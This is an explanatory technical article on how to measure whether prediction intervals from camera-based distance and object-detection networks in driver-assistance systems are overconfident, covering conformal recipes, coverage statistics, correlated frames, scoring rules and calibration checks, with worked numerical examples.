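# Overconfident prediction intervals in safety-critical perception: measuring coverage failures, and why fixed intervals from validation data fail

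## What is a prediction interval, and when is it overconfident?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Engineers attach these intervals to neural network estimates of distances, object outlines and angles from camera images, because a vehicle's software uses those estimates to brake and steer. Intervals are overconfident when they miss the true value more often than their stated probability allows, for example when 90% intervals miss it more than 10% of the time. The vehicle then drives with less safety margin than the intervals imply.

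A car with one forward camera might use a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead as 45 m. That estimate alone is of little use to the planner, the software that chooses speed and path, because a true distance of 36 m calls for different braking than one of 44 m. In *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Reddy and Liu (2026) explain that adaptive cruise control relies on this distance, which also determines when collision warnings and automatic emergency braking trigger. They also describe the basic weakness of using a single camera. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same pixels, so estimating distance in metres always requires some real-world length that is not in the image. An interval of 42 m to 48 m, stated at 90%, gives the planner a lower distance, 42 m, to brake for.

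Current networks still make large errors of this kind. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent depth networks on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They ran some networks both with and without the camera's true focal length, for a total of 18 evaluations. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. In the best evaluation, the network failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only the overall scale wrong. Road scenes can be much easier. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, one of the better networks failed on 0.3% of images.

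### Coverage

The stated probability of an interval is its nominal coverage, written 1 − α. With α = 0.1 the nominal coverage is 90%. If x is the input image, y the true value and C(x) the interval, the aim is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Engineers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by running the network on m test cases with known true values. The empirical coverage is the share of cases whose true value lies inside the interval, and the miscoverage rate is the share whose true value lies outside. Perception engineers use the similar term "miss rate" for objects that a detector overlooks. If 870 of 1,000 true distances lie inside their 90% intervals, empirical coverage is 87% and the miscoverage rate is 13%. That exceeds the α of 10%, so the intervals are overconfident. The term "overconfident" applies to a collection of intervals rather than a single one, because 90%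 intervals are expected to miss the true value one time in ten.

Intervals can also be too wide. An interval of 0 to 200 m, for example, does not help the planner. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out that a model could achieve perfect coverage with useless intervals by always outputting the whole range of possible values, so they report average width alongside coverage.

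A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed quantity such as a mean. Suppose an engineer compares the network with a laser rangefinder on 10,000 independent occasions, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1.8 m. The 90% confidence interval for the mean error is then about ±0.03 m (1.645 × 1.8 / √10,000), while the 90% prediction interval for the next single distance is about ±3 m. More measurements would keep narrowing the confidence interval, but they would not reduce the scatter of individual errors, so the prediction interval would stay near ±3 m. The individual error matters when the vehicle has to brake.

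### Outputs that can carry an interval

Any numerical output can have a prediction interval. In perception, such outputs include the depth of each pixel, the distance to an object, its heading, its bearing from the camera axis, and the coordinates of the box that a detector draws around it. Networks that turn images directly into controls also output a steering angle, which can have an interval too. A class label such as "cyclist" is not a number, so the counterpart of an interval is a set of candidate classes.

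A box in an image has four coordinates and is wrong if any one of them falls outside its interval, so four separate 90% intervals do not guarantee 90% coverage for the whole box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026), which uses three driving datasets, applies the Bonferroni correction. It divides the permitted miscoverage by four, so that a 90% box consists of four 97.5% intervals. The correction holds however the four errors depend on one another, but the intervals may be wider than necessary.

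Some detectors output a spread with each number they predict. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists several, including Gaussian YOLOv3, which models box coordinates as Gaussian distributions, and MonoFlex, which makes several depth estimates for the same object and combines them using an uncertainty for each. Such a spread can be used to build an interval, but it doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. Ries and colleagues say the raw estimates from the training method they use are typically miscalibrated.

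### Noise and ignorance

The residual is the true value minus the predicted value, and its typical size can depend on the input. Homoscedastic noise has the same variance for all inputs, while the variance of heteroscedastic noise changes with the input. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2024) includes a small artificial example of each, built around the same cosine curve. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere in the homoscedastic example, while in the heteroscedastic example it varies between 0 and 0.4 along the curve.

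Camera distances are heteroscedastic for a reason that a little geometry makes plain. Reddy and Liu measure distance from the letters on a number plate, whose physical height H the regulations fix. A camera with focal length f, counted in pixels, shows the letter h pixels tall, and similar triangles give

D = f H / h, and hence σ_D / D = σ_h / h,

where σ_D and σ_h are the standard deviations of the errors in distance and in pixel height. The pixel error is about half a pixel whatever the distance. On a letter 26 pixels tall at 10 m, that amounts to 1.9%, or 0.19 m. At 20 m the letter is only 13 pixels tall, so the same half pixel becomes 3.8%, or 0.77 m. Doubling the distance has quadrupled the error. The noise here is homoscedastic in pixels and becomes heteroscedastic on conversion to metres.

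Other errors grow more slowly. If a system assumes a width for the car ahead and that width is 10% off, the estimated distance is also 10% off, which is 1 m at 10 m and 4.5 m at 45 m. The measured errors of the number-plate method look more like this proportional growth. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) reports a test with parked vehicles and an accurate rangefinder, in which the mean absolute error rose from 0.07 m at 3 m to 0.23 m at 10 m and 0.55 m at 20 m, always between 2.3% and 2.8% of the distance.

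The error of depth networks varies less regularly with distance. *MapAnything* (2025) compares the estimated and true positions of traffic signs. With the network DepthPro, the median error rose from 2.3 m for signs 5 to 10 m away to 5 m for signs 25 to 30 m away, and the scatter also increased. With DepthAnything-B, the median error peaked at 7 m in the middle of the range and then fell to 4.5 m. Metric3D was off by about 9 m even for nearby signs. Distance is a fair guide to how noisy an output will be, but clearly not the only one. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimated noise in box coordinates also varied with occlusion and image quality.

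Both kinds of noise are aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and remains even with more data of the same sort. Xiong and colleagues give the example that depth is harder to judge on a featureless surface than in a textured scene with strong vanishing lines. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it shrinks as the training data cover more of the possible inputs. Xiong and colleagues illustrate it with an artificial example in which the noise is low and constant, but the training data omit part of the input range, so the model has to guess there.

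*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) examines a detector trained on simulated images taken at a single camera height. When the camera was higher or lower, depth was the biggest source of error. These images need not be noisier than before; the network had no experience of the view. A distant car in heavy rain, by contrast, is a hard input, but the validation data may contain many like it. A new camera height is a distribution shift, a difference between the validation data and the inputs met in use. The line between uncertainty from hard inputs and uncertainty from unfamiliar ones depends on the equipment. For example, one radar reading settles the scale of a blank wall, which no number of single-camera images can do.

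### Two recipes for a fixed interval

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the network on the training set, use residuals on the validation set to set the interval width, and reserve the test set for measuring coverage. Training residuals would make the intervals too narrow, because a large network can fit its training images far more closely than new ones. Validation residuals can also be slightly too small if the developers used that set to choose between networks, so careful teams hold out a further portion, called a calibration set, only for setting the width.

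The simplest interval has the same width for every input. That width is computed once from those residuals, usually in one of two ways.

The standard-deviation recipe (recipe A) pools all n validation residuals r into a single number,

s = √( (r₁² + … + rₙ²) / n ),

and reports the prediction ± 1.645 s. The factor 1.645 leaves 5% of a Gaussian bell curve in each tail, and so 90% between them; for 95% the factor is 1.96. If s is 1.8 m, the car at 45 m gets an interval from 42.0 to 48.0 m. Dewolf and colleagues describe the matching assumption inside a neural network, a Gaussian likelihood of fixed variance, where the network supplies the mean and one σ² serves for all inputs. The parked-vehicle test gives a feel for the pooling. With 100 frames at each of five distances, its root-mean-square errors run from 0.09 m at 3 m to 0.69 m at 20 m and pool to an s of about 0.41 m, so the recipe would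 attach ±0.67 m to every distance in the test.

This recipe assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance for all inputs and follow a Gaussian distribution. The shape of the distribution matters more as the nominal coverage rises. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, ± 1.645 s still covers 90.2% of cases, so a check at 90% would not reveal the problem. But ± 3.29 s, the Gaussian interval for 99.9%, misses 0.95% of cases instead of 0.1%. Jiang and colleagues found a minority of images with badly wrong depth among many good ones, which gives reason to expect heavy tails in depth errors.

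The quantile recipe (recipe B) dispenses with the bell curve. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out as the plainest case of split conformal prediction:

1. Fit the network on the training data.
2. Compute the absolute residual |y − ŷ| for each of the n validation cases, where ŷ is the prediction.
3. Sort these values in increasing order and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
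4. For each new input, report the prediction ± q.

With 1,000 validation cases and α = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest absolute residual. The plain 90% quantile would be the 900th, and the extra place corrects for the finite size of the validation set. With fewer than nine cases, the required position exceeds the number of residuals, so the method gives no finite interval. If q is 2.7 m, the car at 45 m gets an interval from 42.3 to 47.7 m.

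These steps do not require Gaussian errors, equal variance, or an accurate network. An inaccurate network has large residuals, so it gets a large q. Coverage averaged over all inputs is still at least 1 − α if the validation and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

*Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) notes that absolute residuals lead to intervals of fixed width 2q, whatever the features of the input. With q = 2.7 m, a car 8 m ahead in daylight and a half-hidden car 80 m ahead in rain both get an interval of ± 2.7 m.

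## How is the share of true values outside the intervals measured?

An engineer can check whether an interval of ±2.7 m contains the true distance 90% of the time by running the network on images with known distances and counting how many of those distances fall outside the interval. Judging how much chance could have affected the result is harder, as is deciding which objects to count when the network is an object detector.

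### Counting

Suppose the interval for test case i runs from l_i to u_i, and the true value is y_i. Empirical coverage over m test cases is

coverage = (1/m) Σ 1{ l_i ≤ y_i ≤ u_i },

where each term of the sum equals 1 if the true value lies inside the interval and 0 if it lies outside. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, call this the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP, a common name in the literature. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, apply the same formula to networks that estimate a number from an image.

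The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the network and the interval rule, including the width, before opening the test set.
2. Run the network on every test image and store both ends of each interval.
3. Obtain the true values from a better instrument, such as a laser rangefinder, or from human annotators.
4. Count the cases whose true value lies outside, and note on which side and by how much.
5. Divide by m and compare the result with α.

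Careless teams can spoil the first step without noticing. Sluijterman and colleagues describe how this happens with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the scatter of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The user chooses the method's noise variance and can adjust it until coverage on held-out data reaches the intended level. Good coverage is then to be expected on a test set that resembles those data.

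Which side of the interval the true value falls on matters because the consequences differ. A car closer than the lower end of its interval leaves the vehicle too little room to brake, while a car farther away than the upper end only makes the vehicle more cautious than necessary. A total of 10% outside the intervals could be 5% on each side, or 9% on the dangerous side and 1% on the other.

### The effect of chance

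Take 1,000 test cases with 90% intervals, and let 137 true values lie outside. The miscoverage rate p is 13.7%. If the cases are independent, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / m ) = √( 0.137 × 0.863 / 1,000 ) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

and the 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. The range excludes 10%, so chance is a poor explanation and the intervals are very probably overconfident.

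The formula relies on a Gaussian approximation. The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this approximation. It includes every rate at which a count of 137 or more and a count of 137 or fewer would each have at least a 2.5% chance. Here it runs from 11.6% to 16.0%, so the approximation makes little difference. The approximation fails when very few true values lie outside the intervals. If none do, the standard error is zero, which would imply certainty about the rate however few cases were measured.

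When no true values fall outside the intervals, an upper limit on the failure rate can be calculated exactly. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the rule of three. After 1,000 independent cases with no failures, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% coverage at the same confidence takes about 3,000 independent cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

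Many published tests are much smaller. Sluijterman and colleagues list the ten datasets on which researchers usually compare uncertainty methods, and the smallest has 308 records of the water resistance of yachts. Researchers usually keep a tenth of these for testing, which is 31 cases. With so few cases, even perfect 90% intervals would often show coverage anywhere from 80% to 100%. Researchers repeat the split 20 times and average the results, which removes the luck of any one split, but every split uses the same 308 records.

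Measured coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. If an engineer sets a fixed interval from 1,000 calibration cases with the quantile recipe, another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different width, and the interval's actual coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A test on 1,000 further cases adds about the same variation again, so a measured coverage between roughly 87% and 93% is compatible with a method that works exactly as its theory predicts. Averaged over many calibration and test sets, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90.0% and 90.1%. Ries and colleagues give these limits for empirical coverage, but a single test can easily fall outside them.

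### Frames from the same drive

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, but test images from driving rarely are. Consecutive frames show the same road in the same weather, often with the same car ahead. If the network's estimate for that car is wrong in one frame, it will probably be wrong in the next.

Let the 1,000 cases be 20 frames from each of 50 drives, and let ρ be the correlation between two frames of one drive in whether the true value lies outside. Take ρ = 0.3. Then, once one frame has its true value outside, the chance for another frame of the same drive rises from 13.7% to about 40%. The variance of the measured rate grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. With k frames per drive it is

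1 + (k − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7.

The 1,000 frames therefore provide as much information about the rate as 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149 independent cases. The standard error rises to 2.8 points, and the 95% range widens to about 8% to 19%. Because this range includes 10%, the 137 failures are no longer good evidence that the intervals are overconfident.

Labelling more frames from the same drives helps very little. Labelling 100 frames per drive instead of 20 raises the total to 5,000, but it also raises the design effect to 30.7, so the effective number is only 163. Spreading 5,000 frames over 250 drives, with 20 frames each, gives an effective number of 746.

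An engineer can get a realistic range without knowing ρ. One way is to compute the miscoverage rate separately for each drive and divide the standard deviation of the 50 rates by √50 to get a standard error. Another is the bootstrap, which draws whole drives at random, with replacement, and recomputes the rate each time. Drawing single frames instead would again make the range too narrow.

Research datasets often have this structure. One of the test sets of Gustafsson and colleagues has 6,252 images, but they are slices from fewer than a hundred brain scans, roughly a fifth of a set of 484. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) treats every object in an image as a separate sample, although objects in the same image share conditions such as fog. Xiong and colleagues found that their measures of uncertainty quality stabilized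 beyond about 1,000 test points, but they drew those points independently from an artificial distribution. At a design effect of 6.7, it would take nearly 7,000 frames to match 1,000 independent points.

Sluijterman and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence, in which the true relation is a straight line through the origin, y = ax plus noise, and a valid procedure produces a 95% confidence interval for the slope a. The band implied by that interval contains the true line at every x if the interval contains the true slope, and otherwise misses the line everywhere except at the origin. Coverage of the line over a test set is therefore either 100% or 0%, rather than 95%. Prediction intervals are less affected because each observation has its own noise. But if the camera on one test car sits at a slightly different angle, it shifts every distance estimate from that car in the same direction,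 and averaging over more frames from that car does not remove the shift.

Repeated random splits do not remove the problem either. Ries and colleagues split their predictions (1,589 on KITTI) into calibration and evaluation sets 100 times and report that the differences between their methods are significant at the 1% level. Because the splits reuse the same predictions, the tests show that the differences do not depend on one lucky split. Testing whether the differences would recur on other roads requires data from new drives.

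### Why width has to stand beside coverage

Intervals can have exactly the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. If 90% of the vehicles in a dataset are between 6 m and 95 m away, predicting that same range for every vehicle gives 90% coverage, whatever the image shows. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) calls forecasts "sharp" when they are tightly concentrated around one value.

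The simplest measure of sharpness is the mean width, the average of u_i − l_i. It is useful for comparing two networks, or for comparing fixed intervals with ones whose width varies with the input. For boxes, Ries and colleagues also report intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They compute it between the true box and the enlarged box their method outputs, so a needlessly large box gets a low value.

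With two separate numbers it can be unclear which of two methods is better. One may have 92% coverage and a mean width of 7 m, the other 88% and 6 m. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u and a true value y it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,
S = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,
S = (u − l) otherwise.

A lower score is better. With α = 0.1, each metre between the true value and the nearest end of an interval that misses it adds as much to the score as 20 m of width. The interval from 42 m to 48 m scores 6 if the car is at 45 m, 46 if it is at 40 m, and 126 if it is at 36 m.

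The factor 2/α makes the score lowest, on average, for the correct interval. Suppose an engineer moves the lower end of every 90% interval down by 1 cm. This adds 1 cm to the score for every case, but subtracts 20 cm for each case where the true value lies below the interval. The move lowers the average score as long as more than one case in twenty lies below, so the best lower end leaves 5% of cases below it. By the same reasoning, the best upper end leaves 5% above it. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that forecasters get the best expected result under such a score by reporting what they believe.

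If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.8 m, intervals of ±2 m cover 73% of cases and have an average score of 8.8, where lower is better. The correct 90% intervals, ±2.96 m, have an average score of 7.4. Widening the intervals to ±4 m raises coverage to 97% but worsens the average score to 8.3.

The score is in the units of the output, such as metres for distance and pixels for boxes, so it can rank methods on one dataset, but scores from different datasets are not comparable. Each metre by which the true value falls outside the interval counts as much as 20 metres of width. This ratio depends only on the choice of α and does not reflect the harm of a collision.

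### Coverage at many levels

A network may also output a whole probability distribution for each input, which gives an interval at every level from 0 to 100%. The standard-deviation recipe also gives an interval at every level, because the engineer can replace 1.645 with the factor for any other level. In both cases, checking coverage only at 90% leaves the other levels untested.

Kuleshov and colleagues check many levels at once. Let F_i(y) be the probability that the forecast for case i gives to values up to y. For a level p_j, say 0.7, they compute the share p̂_j of test cases in which F_i(y_i) is at most 0.7. If the forecasts are calibrated, that share is close to 0.7. Plotting p̂_j against p_j for a series of levels gives a calibration plot, on which perfect forecasts lie along the diagonal. If only 80 of 100 true values lie below their stated 95% points, for example, the plot has a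 point well under the diagonal, at 0.95 across and 0.80 up. The regression calibration error sums the squared gaps,

cal = Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²,

with weights w_j that Kuleshov and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. Xiong and colleagues compared this error with three other common measures and found it the most stable as the size of the test set changed.

Measuring coverage at a single nominal level can miss errors at other levels. In *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task*, Phan, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a network to draw a box around the animal's face in photographs of cats and dogs, and to estimate the uncertainty of each coordinate. For the right-hand edge, intervals with a nominal coverage of 40% contained only about 20% of the true values, while those with a nominal coverage of 60% contained about 80%. The network was overconfident at the first level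 and too cautious at the second, and a check near 50% might have revealed no problem. Predictions that were always a few pixels off in the same direction would produce this pattern, because narrow intervals would nearly always miss the true edge and slightly wider ones would nearly always contain it.

A curve on the diagonal averages over all test cases, so the intervals can still be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

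### How far outside

A true distance 10 cm outside the interval lowers coverage as much as one 30 m outside. The calibration error has the same weakness because it is computed from shares between 0 and 1 and so has a maximum. Once nearly all true values lie in the extreme tails of their forecasts, moving them further out barely changes the error.

Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Dropout*, propose two measures without this ceiling. Both start from the normalised residual,

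r_i = (y_i − ŷ_i) / σ_i,

where σ_i is the standard deviation that the network predicts for case i. An r of 4 means an error four times as large as the stated standard deviation. If the uncertainties are right and the errors Gaussian, the values of r follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first measure is the Wasserstein distance between the observed values of r and that bell curve. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the average distance you would have to carry the grains to turn one heap into the other. The distance keeps growing as values of r move further out, because grains ten times further out have to be carried ten times as far.

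The second measure is the expected tail loss, which is the mean of the largest 1% of the absolute values of r. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, it is 2.89.

The table shows how these measures change when Gaussian errors are larger than the network predicts. The calibration error uses nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, each with a weight of 1.

| Actual error spread ÷ stated spread | Coverage of 90% intervals | Calibration error | Wasserstein distance | Expected tail loss |
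|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.47 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.59 | 79 | 289 |

Between the last two rows, the errors grow tenfold relative to the stated spread. The Wasserstein distance grows about elevenfold, but the calibration error rises only from 0.47 to 0.59, close to its limit of 0.60 for symmetrical errors like these.

Real networks can behave like this. Sicking and colleagues averaged results over the test data of 14 standard regression datasets, using a related calibration error that compares the shares of cases in equal bins. Networks that output a mean and a variance had an error of 0.614, and a variant called deep evidential regression had 0.626. The two looked equally good by this measure, but their Wasserstein distances were about 2.1 million and 49, respectively. A few stated standard deviations close to zero are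 enough to produce such a large distance, because dividing an ordinary error by a number near zero gives a huge result. Another method, SWAG, had a worse calibration error of 0.828 but a Wasserstein distance of only 1.8.

Xiong and colleagues report a comparable case in an artificial example with a gap in the training data. An ensemble of networks had a calibration error of 0.0145 there, lower than the 0.0229 of an ensemble fitted to data with two separate branches. However, the negative log-likelihood was 36.4 with the gap and only 0.8 with the branches. For Gaussian forecasts, this score contains the squared normalised residual and has no upper limit. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that it is less suitable as a pure test of uncertainty, because more accurate predictions improve it even when the stated uncertainties get worse.

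The tail loss measures how wrong the stated uncertainty is in the worst cases, which is the question most relevant to safety. Sicking and colleagues computed it for three methods that had done well on calibration error, using 110 trained networks per method. On test data that resembled the training data, the methods averaged 4.7, 6.2 and 7.8, compared with an ideal of 2.9, and the worst network of one method reached 92. The large values mostly came from large absolute errors, not from trivial errors paired with even smaller stated uncertainties.

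These measures have limitations. In a test set of 1,000 cases, the tail loss is the average of only ten, and if those ten are frames from the same drive, it describes a single event. The Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to outliers, and Sicking and colleagues mention filtering extreme ones as a possible remedy. For safety questions, filtering would remove the cases of most interest, so it makes more sense to report the distance with and without them. The distance also gives little indication of whether intervals are too wide or too narrow, because it is positive in both cases, although excessive width alone cannot push it above 1.

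For a fixed interval, the stated standard deviation s is the same for every case, so r is the error in metres divided by a constant. The quantile recipe has no s, so an engineer can divide the absolute residual by the half-width q instead. A ratio above 1 means that the true value lies outside the interval, and a ratio of 3 means that the error is three times the half-width.

### Which objects belong in the count

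A detector may output more or fewer boxes than there are objects, so the evaluation software has to pair predicted boxes with true ones before it can compute residuals. An object that the detector missed has no predicted box and therefore no interval, so it is left out of the count. Timans and colleagues state that their method's coverage guarantee holds only for detected objects.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 objects. The detector misses 100 of them, and 90 of the other 900 have true values outside their intervals. The miscoverage rate among detected objects is therefore 90/900, or 10%, as expected for 90% intervals. However, the planner receives no interval or a wrong one for 190 of the 1,000 objects, or 19%. The first rate measures the quality of the intervals and the second measures the quality of the information the vehicle receives, so a report that gives only one should at least state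 its denominator.

The choice matters most when engineers tune the detector. Detectors attach a confidence score to each box and discard boxes below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes faint, distant and half-hidden objects, which tend to have the largest errors. If 200 of 1,000 objects now go undetected and 40 of the other 800 have true values outside their intervals, the miscoverage rate among detected objects falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of all objects without a correct interval rises from 19% to 24%.

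Pairing predicted boxes with true boxes leaves large errors out of the count. The software usually accepts a pair only if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. If a predicted box is the same size as a true box 100 pixels wide but shifted sideways by d pixels, their IoU is (100 − d) / (100 + d), which falls below 0.5 once d exceeds 33. The software then records one missed object and one false detection, and does not count the failed interval. For a distant car only 10 pixels wide, this happens once the shift exceeds 3 pixels.

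A lower IoU threshold excludes fewer large errors. Sicking and colleagues, who also tested a detector, excluded only predictions with an IoU of 0.1 or below, which allows a shift of up to 82 pixels in the same example. Some threshold is hard to avoid, because a box with almost no overlap may belong to another object. But if engineers also apply the threshold to the calibration set, they compute q without the largest residuals. The interval is then too narrow, and a test with the same threshold cannot detect this.

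Ries and colleagues examine some of the boxes that fall below such thresholds. They take true boxes that the detector located poorly, with an IoU under a chosen value, and report how many the enlarged predicted box fully contains.

Studies also differ in what they count as "inside". *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, adds a margin around the predicted box and counts how often the enlarged box contains the entire true box. It also considers a weaker requirement, that the box cover at least a given share of the object's pixels. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) includes containment in the detector's score, so a detection is correct only if the box overlaps the true one sufficiently and contains all of it. Timans and colleagues instead give each edge an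 interval with two ends, which can lead to a different result. Suppose the true left edge of a car is at pixel 100 and the predicted edge is at pixel 70, with a margin of 10 pixels. The enlarged box starts at pixel 60, so this edge passes the containment test, but the two-sided interval runs from 60 to 80 and misses the true edge by 20 pixels.

Coverage measured for whole boxes should be compared with the coverage guaranteed for whole boxes. In their main comparison, Ries and colleagues set α = 0.1 for each of the four coordinates, which guarantees only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% for the box. They measured between 69% and 75%, depending on method and dataset. The intervals therefore exceed their guarantee, although they would look overconfident if compared with 90%. If the four coordinates failed independently, each at a rate of 10%, about 66% of boxes would have all four true coordinates inside their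 intervals. The higher measured figures suggest that failures tend to occur together in the same boxes.

### Errors in the labels

The coverage formula uses the recorded true value, which is itself a measurement. Annotators draw boxes by hand, and lidar distances also contain errors. Every label error enters the residual and looks like a network error.

Suppose the network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.8 m, and an engineer has used an accurate rangefinder to set correct 90% intervals of ±2.96 m. A second team tests these intervals with labels whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the measured residuals have a standard deviation of √(1.8² + 1²) ≈ 2.06 m. The label errors alone then raise the measured miscoverage rate from 10% to 15%.

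If the validation labels had been as poor as the test labels, the recipe would have produced wider intervals, and measured coverage on the test set would have been the expected 90%. Coverage of the real distances would then be higher than 90%, because the intervals would be wider than the network's own errors require. A change in labelling between validation and test can therefore look like a change in the network's performance.

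Some label errors do not average out. If the laser sweep and the camera exposure are 50 milliseconds apart and the gap to the car ahead is closing at 20 m/s, every label is off by 1 m in the same direction. Other label errors make the intervals look better than they are. To save time, annotators may start from a box that a detector proposes and correct it only where it is plainly wrong. The label then contains part of the detector's error, which shrinks the residual and hides failures that an independent measurement would have found. Having a second person label a few hundred images from scratch, or remeasuring some distances with a better instrument, gives an estimate of the size of these errors.

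## How can failures hidden by the average be found?

If 90% intervals contain the true value in 99% of the easier three quarters of cases but in only 63% of the rest, average coverage is still exactly 90%. To find such failures, engineers measure coverage separately on parts of the test set, and the main difficulty is choosing those parts.

### Random uncertainties that pass the test

Prediction intervals can have correct average coverage even when the stated uncertainty is unrelated to the actual noise. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) showed this with an artificial problem in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They drew 50,000 inputs x evenly between 0.1 and 1, and drew each true value from a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation x, so the noise was ten times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0.1. They trained a small network to predict the true value,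 but used a random number between 1 and 10 as its stated standard deviation.

They then used 6,000 further cases to apply the recalibration method that Kuleshov and colleagues had proposed along with the calibration plot. The method replaces each stated probability with the share observed in the data. For example, if 80% of true values lie below the stated 95% points, those points become the 80% points. After recalibration, the random uncertainties had an almost perfect calibration plot.

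If the network predicts the mean accurately, a short calculation from this design gives a recalibrated 90% interval of about ±0.27 times the random number. The narrowest intervals then contain only about 45% of the true values, while the widest contain nearly all of them. Coverage also depends on the input, falling from almost 100% where x is 0.1 to about 77% where x is 1.

Levi and colleagues repeated the test on road images from KITTI. They gave an object detector an extra output for the uncertainty of its bounding boxes and left that output untrained, so its values were arbitrary. After recalibration, the calibration plot for the horizontal position of the box was again almost perfect.

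Even without the recalibration step, a forecast with a random width can meet the definition of calibration. Suppose the true value y follows a standard Gaussian, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero with width |z|, where z is a second standard Gaussian number independent of y. The ratio y/|z| then follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so exactly 90% of true values fall below the stated 90% points, and the same holds at every other level.

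### Comparing errors within bins

The remedy that Levi and colleagues propose is to compare predicted and observed errors only among cases with similar predicted uncertainty. Their condition for a calibrated network is

E[ (y − ŷ)² | σ ] = σ² for every σ,

where σ is the standard deviation that the network predicts. They check it in four steps:

1. Sort the test cases by σ and divide them into N bins of equal size.
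2. In each bin j, compute the root of the mean predicted variance, RMV(j).
3. In the same bin, compute the root-mean-square error, RMSE(j).
4. Average the relative differences, which gives the expected normalised calibration error:

ENCE = (1/N) Σ_j |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

Random uncertainties clearly fail this check, because errors in the highest bin are no larger than those in the lowest. With a properly trained uncertainty output, the KITTI detector had an ENCE between 12.6% and 25.4% across the four box outputs. Observed errors were larger than predicted throughout, so the detector was overconfident. Multiplying every σ by a constant between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced the ENCE to between 4.7% and 8.4%.

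The check can miss failures hidden by the average when the interval is fixed. If σ is the same for every case, sorting by σ doesn't separate the cases, and the ENCE is zero as long as σ matches the overall error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of σ, its standard deviation divided by its mean. A value of zero means that σ carries no information about individual inputs, but it doesn't show where the intervals fail.

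### Good coverage on one test set

In a simulation, researchers can compute coverage separately for each input because they know the true curve and the noise. Sluijterman and colleagues used this to examine two common methods, Monte Carlo dropout and the bootstrap, which here trains 50 networks on resampled data and uses the scatter of their predictions. They generated new data and refitted both methods 100 times, then averaged the coverage at each input. They summarized the results with a Brier score, the mean squared difference between this per-input coverage and the nominal coverage.

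In one simulation, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 + x², but the bootstrap and dropout intervals were both computed as if the noise were the same everywhere. Against a nominal coverage of 90%, the bootstrap intervals covered 86% on average and the dropout intervals 83%, so the bootstrap did better by that measure. Its Brier score was worse, however, at 0.011 against 0.005 for dropout. The square roots of these scores imply that coverage at a typical input was about 10 percentage points away from 90% with the bootstrap and 7 with dropout. The bootstrap had too much coverage at some inputs and too little at others, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. Dropout fell short by a similar amount nearly everywhere. The Brier score penalises excess and shortfall alike, so it does not show which method is safer.

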